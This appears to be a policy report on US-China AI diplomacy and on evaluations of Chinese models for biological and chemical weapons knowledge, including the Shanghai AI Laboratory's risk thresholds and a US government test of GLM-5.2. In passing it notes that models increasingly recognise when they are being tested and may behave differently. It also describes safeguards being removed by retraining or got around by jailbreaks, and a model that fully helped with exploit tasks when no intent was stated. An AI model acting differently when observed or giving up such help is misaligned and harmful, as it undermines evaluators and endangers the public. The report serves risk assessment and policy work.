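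China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, in which their leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The reported passage does not connect proliferation with AI, and China's own arms control papers rarely do.

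The governments may still be interested in non-state actors despite this silence. Summit statements are brief, and officials may prefer to discuss dangerous biological capabilities in private. It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place separately from the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

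### Chen Yixin's order of concerns

An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gives some idea of what Chinese security officials worry about most. Chen heads China's main civilian intelligence agency and published the essay on 13 September, ten days before Xi's visit began. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, the top concern is that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. On that account, misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction ranks third at best.

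The order matches the priorities in China's binding AI rules. It also fits the work of Chen's ministry, which includes catching spies and protecting the political system. A minister responsible for health or laboratories might have chosen a different order.

Chen may still consider weapons misuse important despite ranking it low. Xiao, who takes the danger seriously, also treats disinformation and cyberattacks as more immediate. Someone who ranks risks by likelihood rather than by possible deaths can reasonably put deepfakes above a biological attack. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Chinese policy concentrates on "real, present-day harms", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Such a policy will tend to neglect biological misuse until a serious case occurs.

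### Whether an agreement is feasible

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, wants the two presidents to begin at once. Nathan Paxton makes the case in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September during Xi's visit, starting with new evidence from AI companies. That month Anthropic, an American developer, published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. Google reported that a user had tried to create a guide to developing such a weapon. In one of Anthropic's cases, the safeguards let the model answer because the research was dual-use and had a plausible peaceful purpose.

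Paxton's main argument, however, is about states. Leaders tend to assume the worst of their rivals, and suspicion in one field spreads to others. If the United States pursues superiority in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may also become more suspicious of American intentions on biological weapons. Defensive steps by one side could then look threatening to the other and lead to an arms race. This proliferation argument gives the two governments a reason to talk even if terrorists never use chatbots. Talks on AI would remove only part of the suspicion, because China had complaints about American military biology long before current AI models existed.

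James Lewis considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis 2026), published on 31 August, sets out three conditions for an agreement. The parties must see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that it needs a joint response. They must also keep the number of participants small, which rules out the United Nations as a starting point and companies as equal partners.

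Lewis thinks China fails the second condition because it appears unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously and believes it can manage them without pausing development. He also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Verification is also a problem because breweries and pharmaceutical plants use some of the same equipment as weapons programmes.

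He is also less worried about the weapons themselves, which he regards as easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use. He argues that AI may help design them but does not remove the reasons not to use them. To support this, he wrongly says that the only biological attacks have been on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, which Chinese negotiators are unlikely to forget, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. His point about practical difficulty is still good, though the risk of infecting one's own side is a weaker restraint on a group that welcomes mass death than on a government.

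The September agreement partly answered Lewis's charge that China would not engage, since it created the dialogue less than a month after he wrote. It did not meet his other conditions. The two governments promised to exchange views but did not agree on limits, and neither has publicly committed to discussing biological weapons in the dialogue.

Chinese experts have the opposite suspicion to Lewis's. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Sun told AFP that both countries were developing a more realistic understanding of AI risks, but that China feared "security" might become a tool to restrict its technology. American officials have given them grounds for this. Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead in AI, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department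 restricted remote access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

China's own export controls weaken this complaint, and it is a better argument against chip controls than against safeguards for biology. A rule that both countries' models must refuse certain requests about pathogens would not cost either side much commercially or require China to accept foreign limits on its computing power.

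The smaller proposals are therefore the least open to these objections. Qi's parallel limits on chemical and biological answers would need no treaty or inspectors abroad, and each government could apply them to its own companies. They would still depend on trust, because neither side could be sure how the other tested its models. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could help with that if it included biology. The two governments could also agree that the incident channel covers attempts to use AI for weapons of mass destruction, and decide how much information about a suspect each would have to share.

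## Tests of Chinese AI models for weapons-related knowledge

Chinese researchers were testing AI models for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge more than a year before Bessent proposed that the two countries compare their methods. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models, eight of them Chinese, and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that it could not rule out that most of the 18 had crossed its warning line for biological and chemical risks. A year later, a US government test found that one of the best Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models. Neither result shows that a beginner could make a weapon with these models.

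### Red lines and yellow lines

The thresholds come from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a non-binding document that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The first version dates from 2025 and the second from July 2026. Its version numbers are unrelated to those of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

A red line in this framework is an intolerable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, which the laboratory defines through a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy a green model as usual with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer should suspend its development or deployment until the risk is under control. The weapons entry in TC260's Framework 2.0 does not link findings about a model to decisions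 about releasing it.

For biology, the laboratory considers three scenarios: AI could make known agents easier to obtain, make existing ones more harmful, or speed up the development of new ones. It also sorts the people who might misuse AI in these ways into four groups. The table, based on work by Rose and colleagues (2024), gives the uplift that experts expect each group to gain from two abilities of a language model.

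| Who might misuse the model | Expert-level knowledge and reasoning | Troubleshooting laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with hundreds of researchers and good facilities | Considerable uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Groups with tens of researchers | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Highly skilled individuals | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Novices with basic equipment at home | Not among those expected to gain considerably | Significant uplift |

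These are hypotheses, not measurements, but they are more useful to a tester than either version of TC260's weapons entry. The "non-experts" of Framework 1.0 are in the bottom row, while the "extremists or terrorists" of Framework 2.0 could be in any row. If the experts are right, a novice gains most from a model that can explain why an experiment failed. Removing sensitive documents from the training data, TC260's main remedy, might reduce that ability less than it reduces factual knowledge.

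The yellow and red lines are imprecise. For hacking, the laboratory proposed a warning if a model's safety score fell below 0.6 on one benchmark or 0.5 on another. Every model scored above both, but the laboratory said it could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow line. It also wanted cybersecurity experts to judge whether a model had crossed the red line, instead of relying on automated scores alone. Biological risk is even harder to judge, because these biology tests consist only of questions and answers, while a hacking test can carry an attack through to the end on a simulated network.

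### The 2025 tests

Of the eight Chinese models, two came from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight are open-weight. The other ten models came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The laboratory ran three experiments on biological and chemical risk. The first tested whether models could find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. It used two public benchmarks, BioLP-Bench (800 test cases) and LAB-Bench (more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions). The other two tested the models' hazardous biological and chemical knowledge and how readily they refused inappropriate requests for it.

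| Test | What the model has to do | Score of human experts |
|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Find the planted error that would make a protocol fail | 38.4% |
| LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA | Choose the right correction to a protocol | 79% |
| LAB-Bench: SeqQA | Interpret biological sequences | 79% |
| LAB-Bench: Cloning Scenarios | Solve 33 hard problems in molecular cloning | 60% |
| LAB-Bench: LitQA2 | Find information in research papers | 70% |
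| LAB-Bench: SuppQA | Find information in the supplements to papers | 85% |
| LAB-Bench: DbQA | Find information in biological databases | 75% |

These tests cover ordinary biology. The laboratory used them because the same skills serve research and weapons. A high score shows that a model would be a good laboratory assistant, which is a concern only in combination with other evidence. Experts found fewer than two in five of the planted errors in BioLP-Bench, so beating them shows that a model did well at a difficult reading exercise, but does not show that it could run the experiment.

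The laboratory gave the models no tools, although four of the six parts of LAB-Bench were designed for models that can search or use software. The scores on those four parts probably understate what the models could do in normal use.

No model crossed a red line in any area. On biology and chemistry, the laboratory was "unable to rule out the possibility of most models residing in the yellow zone", and said that a firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This finding reflects the limits of the tests as much as the models' abilities. It covers American, French and Chinese models together, so it is not evidence that the Chinese models were more dangerous than the others.

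The framework prescribes controlled deployment for a yellow model, but the weights of all eight Chinese models were already public when the laboratory tested them. If any of the eight was yellow, its developer could no longer comply.

The laboratory did not test autonomous biological research, the use of specialised biological software, or the abilities of models trained on biological data, because no standard benchmarks existed for them. It warned that these abilities could give a "qualitatively different" degree of uplift. The gap has probably become more important since then. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes AI-enabled biological tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows.

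### Later editions and Concordia AI's monitoring

The next edition of the laboratory's report, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), published in February 2026, omits biology and chemistry. It updates the sections on hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, still lists biological and chemical risks among seven areas for evaluation, and the second version of the framework has red lines for both. But version 1.5 does not show whether newer models have moved closer to those lines.

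Concordia AI has tried to make testing more regular through a monitoring platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform started with a report for the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers biological risks, chemical risks, hacking and loss of control. Repeated tests by one organisation are valuable because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and occasional outside tests do not show trends.

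The trend on misuse seems to be positive. In their newsletter, published by Concordia AI, Wagner and Lindblad announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Misuse in that headline covers hacking as well as biology and chemistry, so the improvement may be uneven. Better safeguards also do not mean less knowledge, because a model can become both more likely to refuse and more capable of helping in the same year.

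### An American test of GLM-5.2

The most detailed foreign evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI examined GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

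CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It answered less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. It was moderately robust against publicly known methods of getting around refusals, and these methods often made its answers less detailed.

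CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, including any separate filters their developers had added for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, without anything Z.ai might add to its online service. Some of the gap may therefore come from those filters rather than from how the companies trained their models. The comparison is still fair for judging misuse, since anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did. But it is weak evidence about Z.ai's online service, which a Chinese compliance test under GB/T 45654-2025 would examine.

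CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer counted as compliance. But CAISI's general science results make it hard to dismiss the answers as ignorant. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts do not. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 90.9% and below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5%. In the Shanghai tests a year earlier, the best Chinese models had scored 69.7% on the same set. The two organisations used different settings, which may explain part of the rise but are unlikely to explain all of a gain of more than 20 points.

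This evidence suggests that the best Chinese open models had nearly caught up with American ones in scientific knowledge by mid-2026, but that a clear difference remained in which requests they refused. The evidence comes from the US government, which has a commercial and strategic interest in the result, though CAISI's report does not seem one-sided. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted several attacks better than other Chinese models, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

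GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing software exploits without stating one. This weakness probably matters for biology too, because a biology question that reads like ordinary research poses the same difficulty. Such questions are also the kind that the Chinese national standard handles worst.

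Foreign governments have not tested every leading Chinese model on biology. British and American officials jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they concentrated on hacking, as indicated by the title of their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Refusals and open weights

Refusal rates are a weak measure for a model that people can download, and some Chinese developers now accept this. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published joint guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It explains that once the weights are public, safety training is the developer's only safeguard that still applies, and that a small amount of further training can undo it. CAISI likewise calls its own results a lower bound, because they measure misuse through prompting alone.

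A tester should therefore ask what a capable team could get from the model after altering it. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate such alterations before release and treat the result as the model's real capability. An open-weight model would then cross a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They would allow full release only if the risk from modified versions were also broadly acceptable. They propose staged release or access for vetted researchers for a model in the yellow zone, and no release for one in the red zone.

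Refusals still have some value, because the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that most people depend on a version hosted by someone else. But one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, so the protection may last only until a team does this. Data filtering, which Tse and colleagues rank among the most durable defences, does not have this weakness.

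Tse and colleagues partly accept the argument that a new open model adds little danger if similar help is already easy to get, and they would test models well below the frontier more lightly. But they point out that a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one, even if each release looks harmless compared with the last.

Their thresholds are harder for outsiders to check because they rest on an overall judgement of the danger of a release against society's ability to withstand harm, with no separate test for each factor. One factor is whether DNA suppliers must check orders. China does not explicitly require this, so on this reasoning Chinese developers should be more careful about openly releasing models with biological capabilities than if it did. Because people abroad can download the same weights, screening in the country with the weakest checks may matter more than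 screening in China.

### What Chinese developers disclose

According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company cited dual-use risks when it announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. It first gave the model to vetted security partners for evaluation in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai's practice did become more careful, though the term "security partners" suggests that its main worry was hacking. Their account includes no biology or chemistry scores.

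DeepSeek disclosed in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1 that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible if people can still get round the model's safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite the paper for both points, and as an example of good practice because it went through peer review.

No Chinese developer in these accounts has published a pass mark for biology and chemistry, but the American company xAI has one. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on these subjects in an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That is almost exactly the 95% refusal rate in China's national standard, though the Chinese figure is an average across everything a chatbot should refuse, not just biology and chemistry. A Chinese regulator could easily copy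 xAI's threshold. Like all refusal rates, however, it would be a weaker safeguard once a company released the model's weights.

### From a test score to a weapon

The tests measure reasonably well what a model knows about biology and chemistry and whether it will share it when asked. They do not measure whether a novice with the model could make a weapon. The Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges that the most direct test of that would be a human uplift study, and describes its own benchmarks as a proxy useful for deciding which models need a closer look.

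Such tests can overstate or understate the real risk. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises that international expert report's view that AI can help with laboratory instructions and troubleshooting, but that its effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because producing such weapons is difficult in practice. Testing a model without tools or retraining, however, may miss much of what a determined group could extract from it. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is becoming less reliable evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

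None of these tests covers nuclear weapons or missiles, which make up half of TC260's list. No published Chinese test results comparable to those for biology support the official warning about these weapons.

### Links to the official texts

In the public record, no official Chinese text on AI and weapons appears to cite a score from these tests. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 warning that AI could lower the barriers to "designing, synthesizing, acquiring, and deploying" chemical and biological threats nearly repeats the wording of TC260's Framework 1.0 from the year before. The laboratory credits its stages of weapons development and types of attacker to the Frontier Model Forum, the International AI Safety Report, and Rose and colleagues, so both texts may have drawn their wording from the same international literature.

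Wang Yingchun, who praised Framework 2.0 on the CAC's website, works at the Shanghai laboratory, and research laboratories contributed to the framework. Its drafters could easily have known about the July tests when they finished the text that September. If they did, the tests had little visible effect on the weapons entry, which sets no thresholds.

The white paper of November 2025 links AI with dual-use chemicals, and it appeared four months after the laboratory tested models for chemical knowledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the OPCW workshop, rather than the tests, may explain the link, even though Concordia AI would have had good reason to claim some influence.

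In the clearest documented link between official texts and the experts, the experts drew on an official text rather than the reverse. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's framework for its advice on open models (they call it version 2.0, but their reference is to version 3.0 of September 2026). TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users the risks and responsibilities of using a downloaded model. Concordia AI and Z.ai turned that general advice into conditions for release, including worst-case tests.
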